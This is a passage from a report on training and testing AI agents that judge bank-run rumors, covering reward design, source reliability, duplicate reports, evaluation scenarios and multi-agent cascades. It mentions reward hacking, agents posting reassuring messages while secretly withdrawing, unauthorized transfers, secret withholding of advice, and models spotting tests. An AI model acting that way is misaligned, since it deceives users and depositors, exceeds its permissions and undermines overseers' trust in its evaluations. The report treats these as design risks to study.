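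Ye and colleagues then tested separately how well the model found evidence and how well it judged it. They gave the same readers two sets of articles, one found by the trained model and one by the untrained model. The readers scored 0.011 to 0.016 better with the trained model's articles. When both models read the same articles, the trained one scored about 0.06 better. It had therefore learned mainly to turn evidence into probabilities, and it still forecast less well than the crowd.

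### Learning when to change one's mind

Training an agent to reject every alarming message is as bad as training it to believe them all. In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (Stengel-Eskin et al., 2024), training models only to resist persuasion helped them reject wrong answers but made them much worse at accepting right ones. Training them only to accept persuasion had the opposite effect. Models trained to do both had the best overall accuracy.

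Telling a model that it will benefit from being accurate is not enough. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) tested this with models that debated each other. When their instructions included a payoff for correct answers, the models switched from right answers to wrong ones as often as they did without it.

These experiments test whether a model keeps or changes its answer, but a rumor usually calls for a change in probability, such as from 0.1% to 5.7%. *BASIL* (2025) is closer to this case. It asks a model for its prior, for the probability of the evidence if the claim is true and if it is false, and for its posterior. It then trains the model to give posteriors that follow from the other three numbers by Bayes' rule. A model can follow the rule and still be wrong if it misjudges the evidence. For example, if it starts at 5.7% and gives a forwarded post a likelihood ratio of 60, it will correctly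 calculate a 78% probability that the bank is failing, even if the post adds almost no new evidence.

### Learning whom to trust

A source's past accuracy can help an agent judge a claim that it can't check. *Epistemic Context Learning* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models learn to use such a record. A model solved math problems after seeing the answers of two other agents, one of which had been right in all five earlier rounds and the other wrong in all five. A small model rewarded only for correct final answers reached 73% accuracy. When the researchers made both agents wrong, accuracy fell to 5%, because the model had learned to copy one of their answers. When the previously reliable agent was wrong and the other was right, accuracy was still 62%, so the model had made little use of their records.

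Splitting the task remedied this, raising accuracy to 81%. The model first saw only the earlier rounds and earned a reward for naming the reliable agent, and then it saw the new problem. Adding the same reward without splitting the task lowered accuracy to 62%, because the model guessed who was reliable from the current answers. This is reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward without learning what the developer intended.

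Zhou and colleagues warn that a model trained this way may trust a source too much after the source has failed or been compromised. The Associated Press had an excellent record when hackers posted from its Twitter account in 2013. An agent therefore has to assess both whether a message really comes from the source and how reliable the source has been.

Repetition can also override a model's judgment of sources. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) found that 13 models generally preferred claims from governments or newspapers to claims from social media users. Showing the social media claim twice reversed this preference, even when the same user was named both times. Telling the models to ignore repetition helped but usually did not restore the original preference.

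Schuster and colleagues then trained a small model to respond to a repeated claim as its original version had without the repetition. Combined with an instruction to consider credibility, this training cut the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% and preserved at least 72.5% of the original preferences. The test used invented facts and multiple-choice questions, so it doesn't show how the model would handle a busy chat.

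Developers can also remove copied reports before the model sees them. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) found that the model phi4 accepted 21% of false claims when it saw one report of each, and 90% when it saw three identical reports. In a later test on real news articles with inserted claims, phi4 accepted 57% to 67% of the false ones. When it was shown only one report from each group of detected copies, it accepted 9% of the false claims, and its acceptance of true claims fell by 2.4 percentage points.

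Software that compares wording missed every copy that a language model had rewritten. A second test, which checked whether a report named any new people, places or organizations, caught most of these. But phi4 still accepted 34% of false claims when the rewriter had added invented details. Metales and colleagues found no solution for sources that coordinate without copying each other. A filter is a good first step, but the agent still has to learn to consider how the sender of a message could know what it claims.

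### A proposed training ground

A simulated bank could train all five skills together. The design below is a proposal, though the published work covers parts of it. FRAIL could supply the other depositors.

1. A program decides whether the bank is failing and hides the answer. It also decides whether the bank has a harmless technical outage.
2. It generates a dated stream of messages. Some come from customers with direct knowledge, and others are copies, rewrites or jokes. The program records the origin of each one.
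3. The agent can read the bank's accounts, make a test payment, write to the author of a message or alert the treasurer. Each step takes simulated time, during which the bank may close.
4. The program gives the agent a user with a certain balance, insurance cover, transfer cost and set of permissions.
5. A second model plays an attacker. It earns a reward when a false post makes the agent leave a sound bank or stay in a failing one.

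A useful exercise would be to give the agent the same messages but change the user. Its estimate of how likely the bank is to fail should be the same for a company with $500,000 in uninsured deposits as for one whose deposits are fully insured, but its recommendation should differ. If the estimate rises with the user's exposure, the agent is confusing how bad a failure would be with how likely it is.

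| Skill | Possible training signal |
|---|---|
| Estimating the probability | Distance from the exact posterior, which the program can calculate |
| Discounting copies | Change in the estimate when a pure copy arrives, which should be zero |
| Seeking a useful check | Expected saving from the check, minus the cost of the delay |
| Applying the threshold | The user's expected cost, with a penalty for exceeding permission |
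| Stating uncertainty | Whether a second model can recover the estimate and number of sources from the alert alone |

Training with a known exact posterior has a major advantage over training on real events. A real bank either fails or survives, so a developer never learns whether an estimate of 5.7% was right. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) found in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* that fine-tuning on the outputs of an ideal Bayesian reasoner makes a model behave almost like one, while fine-tuning on the true answers falls short of this.

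A calculated teacher may also be better at choosing checks. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) compared Bayesian teachers with a 70-billion-parameter language model. In a task of identifying a hidden circuit, the language model chose the most informative question only 30% of the time. It was the easiest teacher for students to imitate, but only because it was the most predictable. For the company, the most informative check is not always the best one. A successful test payment, for instance, gives some evidence about the bank, but too little to change the decision.

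The main weakness of this design is that developers have to invent the probabilities. If every simulated rumor has a likelihood ratio of 60, the agent will learn to use 60. The program should therefore vary how often sound banks attract rumors and give the agent past messages so it can estimate the rate. Developers could add replays of real panics, but there are few of them, and a model trained on accounts of Silicon Valley Bank's collapse could predict the outcome from those accounts rather than from the rumors.

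### How a reward can teach the wrong lesson

Judging decisions in **hindsight** can penalize a sound precaution. After the first message, the company's agent should favor a transfer, even though it will usually prove unnecessary. If the training program counts an unnecessary transfer and a missed failure as equal mistakes, not transferring is scored as correct 94% of the time. The agent then learns to transfer only when the chance of failure exceeds 50%, instead of 1%.

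Charging the real costs of $500 and $50,000 solves this on average, but GRPO can bring the problem back because it divides by the spread of rewards in each group. Suppose half of the attempts in a group move the money, half leave it, and all face the same outcome. The movers end up $500 behind if the bank survives and $50,000 ahead if it fails. The division makes these gaps the same size, and because the bank usually survives, training again favors staying. This follows from the formula, not from a published experiment. In a simulation, the program can avoid hindsight by charging the expected costs at the true posterior, $470 for moving and $2,830 for staying, whatever happens to the bank.

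**Too many false alarms** can teach an agent to ignore warnings. If only one alarm in 1,000 is true, an agent that always predicts 0% gets a nearly perfect Brier score of 0.001. But if the developer adds failing banks until half the alarms are true, the agent may learn to predict 50% when it should predict 5.7%. A better approach is to vary the share of failing banks and tell the agent that share each time, so that it learns to use a prior instead of memorizing one. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends a similar balance for tests, pairing the same question with true updates, plausible false ones and insufficient evidence. Counting both right and wrong changes of answer then shows whether a model has become better at judging evidence or just easier to persuade.

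**Rewarding only the user's balance** teaches an agent to run first. In the example of the forty companies, moving its money costs each company less than staying, whatever the others do, so training will favor moving. The agent might also learn to post reassuring messages that keep other depositors in the bank while it withdraws, or to make a profitable transfer without permission, because the reward penalizes neither.

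### Outcomes, reasoning or everyone's welfare

Rewards based on outcomes are useful because an agent can't improve its score with persuasive arguments, but they are slow and noisy. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (Chai, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examined 150 attempts by leading models to forecast 30 live questions. Attempts with flawed reasoning predicted the right outcome about as often as those with sound reasoning, so outcomes alone would have rewarded both.

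Chai and colleagues instead had another model grade the agent's reasoning before anyone knew the outcome. The grades covered its searches, evidence, inferences, probabilities and record-keeping, including how it treated unverified and repeated reports. A serious violation, such as inventing a fact, set the reward to −1 regardless of the other grades. A similar rule could penalize every unauthorized transfer, even a profitable one.

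The trained model scored 0.147 on 126 Polymarket questions (lower is better), which beat much larger models but not the market's 0.134. Training worked best when the agent regularly wrote down its evidence and current estimate, then discarded the raw search results. Without this step, one of the two training methods made the model do worse on those questions than the untrained model.

If flawed reasoning is right as often as sound reasoning, as the 150 attempts suggest, the grader may be rewarding a style that doesn't improve forecasts. With only 30 questions, however, luck may have hidden a real difference, and the later gains suggest that the grades contain useful information. The agent could still learn to write whatever earns high grades, so a developer should keep checking the grades against outcomes that the grader had no access to.

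A reward based on the welfare of all simulated depositors addresses a problem that the other two rewards do not. Forty agents can each estimate 5.7% correctly, reason well and still start a run together. A shared reward based on their average loss would train them to leave their deposits in the bank.

There are serious objections to using this reward for transfers. It may train an agent to hold back secretly, which would make its advice untrustworthy, and it leaves users exposed when other developers' agents run. What agents learn also depends on how often runs destroy sound banks in the simulation. If runs never do, the reward teaches agents to move together.

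The welfare reward is easier to justify for what an agent tells others than for the transfers it makes. Declining to repeat a rumor does the user almost no harm and can prevent harm to every other depositor. For transfers, the developer can train the agent to minimize the user's expected cost within the user's permissions, and use the full population simulation to test what happens when thousands of copies follow that training.

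## Testing how an agent handles rumors

A developer who has trained an agent on simulated banks can't use the same banks to test whether the training worked, because the agent may have learned their quirks. Researchers have built good tests for parts of the problem, mainly how models weigh conflicting sources and how trading agents react to false news.

### Recognizing the better source and relying on it

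A model can identify the more reliable of two sources and then take no notice of it. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, tested 13 models on 500 invented scenarios. In one part of the test, two sources disagree. One was right in seven of its eight earlier reports, the other in four of eight. The model has to name the source with the better record and, in a separate request, choose which claim to support. The researchers then swap the two records, leave everything else alone and measure how far the choices shift:

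effect = share choosing claim B when B's source has the better record − share choosing B when A's source has it

| Model | Identified the better source | Effect of swapping the records |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100% | 88 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99% | 33 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 points |

When all else is equal, an agent should side with the source that has the better record, so the low figures look like failures. Better prompts can partly fix this. In Qwen3.5-27B, restating the relevant facts raised the effect from 1 point to 26, and organizing them by source and adding a principle for weighing evidence raised it to 64.

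Asking an agent which sources it trusts is therefore a poor test of what it will do. Schuster and colleagues found a similar mismatch in 38 of 195 comparisons, where a model asked directly which source was more credible named one source although its choices had implied the other.

*Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) describes the test closest to a company's group chat. Six models read a workplace thread in which four sources gave different estimates of the same number, and each model then gave its own estimate. One source sometimes supported its figure with impossible statistics, such as a margin of error about 60 times too narrow for a survey of 2,400 people. When the models reviewed that claim alone, they identified the flaw at least 95% of the time. But in the thread, impossible statistics still increased the source's influence on the models' estimates by about 74% as much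 as valid statistics did. Some models wrote in their reasoning that the numbers looked suspicious but relied on them anyway.

Pradhan and Goley conclude that warnings only make models skeptical of everything. That seems too strong for Claude Opus 4.5. A prompt to check the statistics cut the weight it gave to the impossible ones from 0.67 to 0.43, and to the valid ones only from 0.68 to 0.63. (A weight of 1 means that the model adopts the source's figure, and 0 that it adopts the average of the others.)

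### Copies with a label and copies without one

Zhang and colleagues also distinguished three cases that look alike in a chat. Repeating a report shifted Qwen3.5-27B's choices by 2 points, having a second person relay it shifted them by 6, and giving the second person an observation of their own shifted them by 59. That is roughly the right pattern, but the scenarios described where each report came from, so the model didn't have to infer it.

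Labeling reports as copies of a single source can also make a model overcorrect. Metales and colleagues showed Gemini 2.5 Pro false claims about invented people. It accepted 64% of them after one report and 76% after three identical ones. When a note explained that the three were reprints of one wire story, it accepted none. Three reprints should count as much as one report, so the note should have brought acceptance back to about 64%. The results were almost the same for true claims about invented people. The note hardly changed the results for two smaller models, phi4 and Llama 3.2.

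A researcher needs to know the exact right answer to tell a correct discount from an excessive one. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, used a hidden yes-or-no fact and two sources with three reports each, and varied how strongly the errors in one source's reports were correlated. Every report was right 65% of the time. Three agreeing reports are worth three independent ones if their errors are uncorrelated, 1.70 if the correlation is 0.3, 1.27 if it is 0.6, and one if the reports are copies.

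Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave almost exactly these weights when the prompt stated how the reports were linked. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave too much weight to agreeing reports, and GPT-6 Luna stayed too close to its prior. The researchers then told the models to count each source only once. Opus and Sol followed this instruction perfectly, which made their answers worse whenever the reports contained some independent information. The instruction made Haiku's answers worse when the reports' errors were unrelated and better when the reports were copies.

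The arithmetic is no longer the hard part for the best models, but they still have to find out how reports are linked, and sometimes they can't. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) proves that an agent can't generally tell from the reports alone whether they are copies, because copied and independent reports can look identical yet call for different beliefs. To avoid rewarding lucky guesses, a fair test therefore has to let the agent find out where a message came from, such as by checking a timestamp or questioning an author who replies.

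### Selling on a fake headline

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) reviewed 15 academic designs for trading agents. None described a way to halt trading without waiting for the language model, and none required both a record of where news came from and a second source for it. Seven had released code, and none of that code enforced a loss limit outside the model. These are research prototypes, and the released code can't place real orders, so the review is weak evidence about commercial products.

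The researchers also gave three models 300 shares in a company and, in half of the cases, an unsourced headline that regulators were investigating its accounts. GPT-5.6 Luna sold in 77% of the headline cases, and DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash sold in all of them. They nearly always sold all 300 shares. All three also sold in response to a fake press release that had cut Emulex's market value by $2.2 billion within 16 minutes in 2000.

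Luna behaved differently on two other hoaxes, the 2013 tweet from the Associated Press's hacked account and a 2023 report of an explosion at the Pentagon. It held its shares in 318 of 324 decisions and usually explained that the news needed confirmation. DeepSeek sold in 99% of cases for both hoaxes.

Luna's restraint may be good judgment or just reluctance to sell on that kind of news. The experiment can't show which, because every real event in it was a hoax, so an agent that never sold anything would have had a perfect record.

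None of these tests pairs a true warning with a false alarm that looks the same and has the same deadline, lets the agent spend an hour checking at the risk of acting too late, or varies the user's exposure. Some measures of how models handle conflicting documents ignore reliability. *ConflictScore* (2026), for example, treats every document as equally trustworthy. Wang and Saxena simulated a genuine fall in a company's value, but they were testing whether their safeguards would trap investors, not whether a model could recognize true news.

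### Scenarios that differ in one respect

A better test would start from one scenario and change one thing at a time. In the scenario, the company's agent reads at 9:30 that the bank has frozen withdrawals. The agent has permission to move up to $500,000 to accounts the company owns. The proposed design below uses illustrative figures.

| What changes | Two versions | What a good agent does |
|---|---|---|
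| Truth | The bank is failing, or it is sound | Gives the same estimate until it checks, then different ones |
| Source | An anonymous member, or a bookkeeper with direct knowledge | Gives the bookkeeper more weight |
| Copies | One post, or the same post and six forwards | Gives the same estimate |
| Insurance | $500,000 uninsured, or everything insured | Gives the same estimate but acts differently |
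| Time left | The last wire leaves in six hours, or in 20 minutes | Skips an hour-long check when only 20 minutes remain |
| Check | A reliable one-hour check exists, or none does | Checks first if it can, otherwise decides at once |

Test writers need to take the most care when varying whether a rumor is true. If the messages about failing banks differ from those about sound ones, the agent may learn to spot the test writer's style. Matched pairs avoid this by using identical messages and changing only what the agent would find if it checked. If an agent can still tell which bank is failing before it checks, something else in the test is revealing the answer.

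Combining six changes with two versions each produces 64 scenarios, which gives 32 matched pairs for each change. Models don't always give the same answer twice, so the developer should run each scenario perhaps 20 times, or 1,280 runs in all.

The test should include some second posts that are independent reports, because otherwise an agent could do well by ignoring everything after the first message. It should also include some false rumors about banks that look weak. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models adopt a wrong answer more often if they already considered it plausible, so a test that uses only far-fetched rumors would make agents look safer than they are.

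### Six measures

**Calibration** is easy to score against a simulation's exact posterior, *b*. Shao and colleagues use the fact that an agent that states *q* has an expected Brier score of:

*b* × (1 − *b*) + (*q* − *b*)²

No agent can avoid the first term, which is 0.053 when *b* is 5.7%. The second term is the agent's own error, which is 0.002 for an agent that states 1% and 0.52 for one that states 78%.

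**Change in belief per duplicate post** should be zero for a pure copy. Percentage points are a poor unit for it, because the same evidence moves a belief of 50% much further than a belief of 1%. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) uses decibans, which measure the change in odds whatever the starting belief:

change = 10 × log₁₀(odds after ÷ odds before)

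An agent whose probability estimate rises from 5.7% to 78% after a forwarded post has moved by about 18 decibans. In that study, 16 pieces of real evidence moved models toward the truth by only 1.4 to 4.4 decibans on average.

**Cost above the best available decision** is how much more the agent's choice costs the user, on average, than the best choice it could have made with the same information, time and permissions. This is the most important of the six because it accounts for the user's stakes.

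A **missed failure** occurs when the agent leaves money in a failing bank despite having the time and authority to move it. A **false withdrawal** occurs when the agent moves money out of a sound bank. A false withdrawal isn't always a mistake, since the company should accept many of them at a 5.7% chance of failure.

**Rumors repeated without a caveat** are messages in which the agent passes on the claim without naming its source or saying that nobody has confirmed it. The test should count messages to outsiders separately from alerts to the treasurer.

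### Two agents that ignore the evidence

Suppose one agent always withdraws the money and states a 100% chance of failure, while another never withdraws and states 0%. Both face 1,059 banks with the original rumor, 60 of which are failing. As before, a needless transfer costs $500, and a failure costs $50,000 if $500,000 is uninsured or $100 if everything is insured.

| | Always withdraws | Never withdraws |
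|---|---|---|
| Correct about the bank | 5.7% | 94.3% |
| Missed failures | 0% | 100% |
| False withdrawals | 100% | 0% |
| Brier score | 0.943 | 0.057 |
| Cost above the best decision: | | |
| $500,000 uninsured, no check available | $0 | $2,360 |
| $500,000 uninsured, perfect one-hour check | $400 | $2,760 |
| Everything insured | $465 | $0 |

The agent that never withdraws is right 94% of the time and has a nearly perfect Brier score, but it costs the uninsured company far more. (The row with a check assumes a 2.5% chance that a failing bank closes during the hour.) Each agent makes the best decision in one of the three situations, so a test with only that situation would give it a perfect score. Both also get the best score, zero, on duplicate posts, because they don't respond to anything they read. The independent reports would reveal this flaw, because an agent should respond to those.

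A test with so few failing banks would measure missed failures badly. The developer can make half of the banks fail, start every run afresh so that the agent can't notice, and then restore the realistic proportion *p*:

average cost = *p* × missed-failure rate × *L* + (1 − *p*) × false-withdrawal rate × *c*

The missed-failure rate needs a large sample. At *p* = 5.7%, an error of 5 percentage points in that rate changes the estimated cost per rumor by about $140, compared with about $24 for the same error in the false-withdrawal rate.

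### Why one agent is not enough

An agent can pass all of these tests and still be dangerous in large numbers. Wang and Saxena measured agents' decisions, then simulated a market for a thinly traded stock in which agents followed those decisions. After the fake headline about an investigation, 100 DeepSeek agents pushed the price at least 5% below its true value in 2% of runs. Although the individual agents were the same, this happened in 92% of runs with 200 agents and in every run with 300 or more.

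The timing of decisions also affected how often crashes occurred. When 400 agents decided at intervals varying from one to ten minutes, instead of every four minutes, the share of runs with a crash fell from 100% to 13%. With 600 agents deciding at varied intervals, the share was 97%.

Comparing precautions requires testing many agents together, because a precaution that is sensible for one agent can backfire when all of them use it. A stop-loss order, for example, sells automatically once the price falls to a set level. In the simulation, giving one to every agent caused the price to fall by more than half in 400 of 450 shocks, because each wave of sales triggered the next. Freezing new orders for ten minutes after a sharp drop worked much better, reducing the average fall after the headline from about 9.6% to 1.1%.

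A second stage can reuse the answers from the first, which takes far less computation than running thousands of live agents. Wang and Saxena checked this shortcut in some runs by having Luna make each agent's decisions live during the ten minutes after the headline. With 200 agents, the market crashed in nine of ten runs, the same as with the recorded decisions.

### Predicting a cascade from one agent

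When agents react to each other, the first stage has to record what each one sees of the others. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, did this for agents that decide whether to share a political post. The method has four steps:

1. Tell a single agent that *m* of the *k* accounts it follows support the post, and ask whether it would share it. Repeat this 200 times. The share of yes answers is *f*(*m*, *k*).
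2. Work out the chance that the agent has shared by the time *m* contacts have. It gets a new chance each time another contact shares, so this is one minus the chance that it declined every time: *F*(*m*, *k*) = 1 − (1 − *f*(1, *k*)) × … × (1 − *f*(*m*, *k*)).
3. Use these chances in standard equations for how things spread on a network to predict the final number of sharers.
4. Compare the prediction with full simulations in which a language model makes every decision for 1,000 agents.

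Suppose every agent has three contacts and shares with probability 10%, 20% and 50% as the first, second and third contact share. Then *F* is 10%, 28% and 64%. Let *q* be the chance that a given contact ends up sharing. If 5% of agents start the rumor, *q* has to satisfy:

*q* = 0.05 + 0.95 × (2*q*(1 − *q*) × 0.10 + *q*² × 0.28)

The bracket covers the contact's other two connections, either one or both of which may have shared. The solution is *q* ≈ 6.2%, and the rumor ends up with about 7% of agents. If the first probability were 82% instead of 10%, it would reach about 90%. (The example is illustrative, but 82% is what Baumann and Starnini measured for one post.)

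The predictions closely matched the full simulations, including how many initial sharers a post needed to take off, but they failed when the researchers ignored how many contacts an agent had. When 2 of an agent's 10 contacts had shared a post, the agent shared it at most 1% of the time. When 20 of 100 contacts had shared it, the agent did so between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. A measurement that records only the percentage of contacts who shared would miss this difference, because the percentage is 20% in both cases.

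Averaging doesn't solve this. In one network, most agents had three to five contacts and a few had over a hundred. Agents with ten or more contacts made up 11% of the population but received 94% of the weight in a simple average that counted each number of contacts once. These agents share at lower percentages, so the average predicted that a post would spread widely from almost no initial sharers, when it actually needed 6% to 15% of agents to start it. For one post on a sparse network, the average instead failed to predict a large cascade. Because the error can go in either direction, no fixed correction would work for every post.

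The close match is less surprising than it sounds because these agents had no memory and saw only the post and the two numbers, so the measurement captured everything that could affect them. The study also used one small model, Mistral 7B, with a prompt to maximize engagement, and it measured sharing, not withdrawals. A company's agent has a record of looking into a rumor an hour ago, so its decisions aren't independent of each other. For that reason, FRAIL probably exaggerated its bank runs.

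The method still suits the group chat. In a chat with forty members, the developer can vary how many of the others the agent is told have moved their money, from 0 to 39. Testing each number 200 times takes 8,000 queries. The developer can then use the answers to simulate a bank, with live agents in a few of the simulations to check for effects of memory. The developer should vary the bank's strength and the share of deposits that agents control, and count the sound banks that fail but would have survived without the agents.

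### When the agent has seen the test before

A model may remember a famous event instead of judging the evidence. In Wang and Saxena's replay of the 2013 tweet, Gemini sold in 28% of decisions when the text named Barack Obama, and most of its other replies mentioned the hack or called the news a hoax. When the researchers replaced his name with "the President", Gemini sold in 96% of decisions. In a replay of Silicon Valley Bank's collapse, remembering the event would make a model more likely to withdraw.

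A developer can easily check whether an agent is relying on its memory of a past event by changing the names. If the agent then behaves differently, it was. An agent that behaves the same may still have recognized the event from other details, so the main test should use invented banks or events from after the model's training. A developer can also let the agent follow real rumors as they appear, without access to money, and record what it would have done. Nobody can know the outcome of these rumors in advance, but banks fail so rarely that measuring how often the agent misses a failure would take years.

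An agent may also recognize that it is being tested. In the PIMMUR audit, models often identified the purpose of an experiment from its instructions. A single dramatic message followed by "What is the probability that the bank will fail?" makes the test obvious. The rumor should arrive among invoices, payroll reminders and small talk, on only some days, and other people in the chat should respond to what the agent writes. The developer can ask for the probability in a separate copy of the conversation, so that the question doesn't influence what the agent does next. Zhang and colleagues likewise kept their questions about sources separate from the choices.

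Finally, the agent may take more risks with simulated money, or move it more readily, because mistakes seem harmless. Payment tools in the test should therefore have the same limits, delays and error messages as the bank's own. The developer can also tell the agent in half of the runs that the money is simulated. If that changes its decisions, results from an openly artificial test can't be trusted. If it doesn't, the agent may have assumed that the money was simulated in every run. A few trials with small real transfers between the company's own accounts could help to check this, although an agent that is careful with $50 might behave differently with $500,000.
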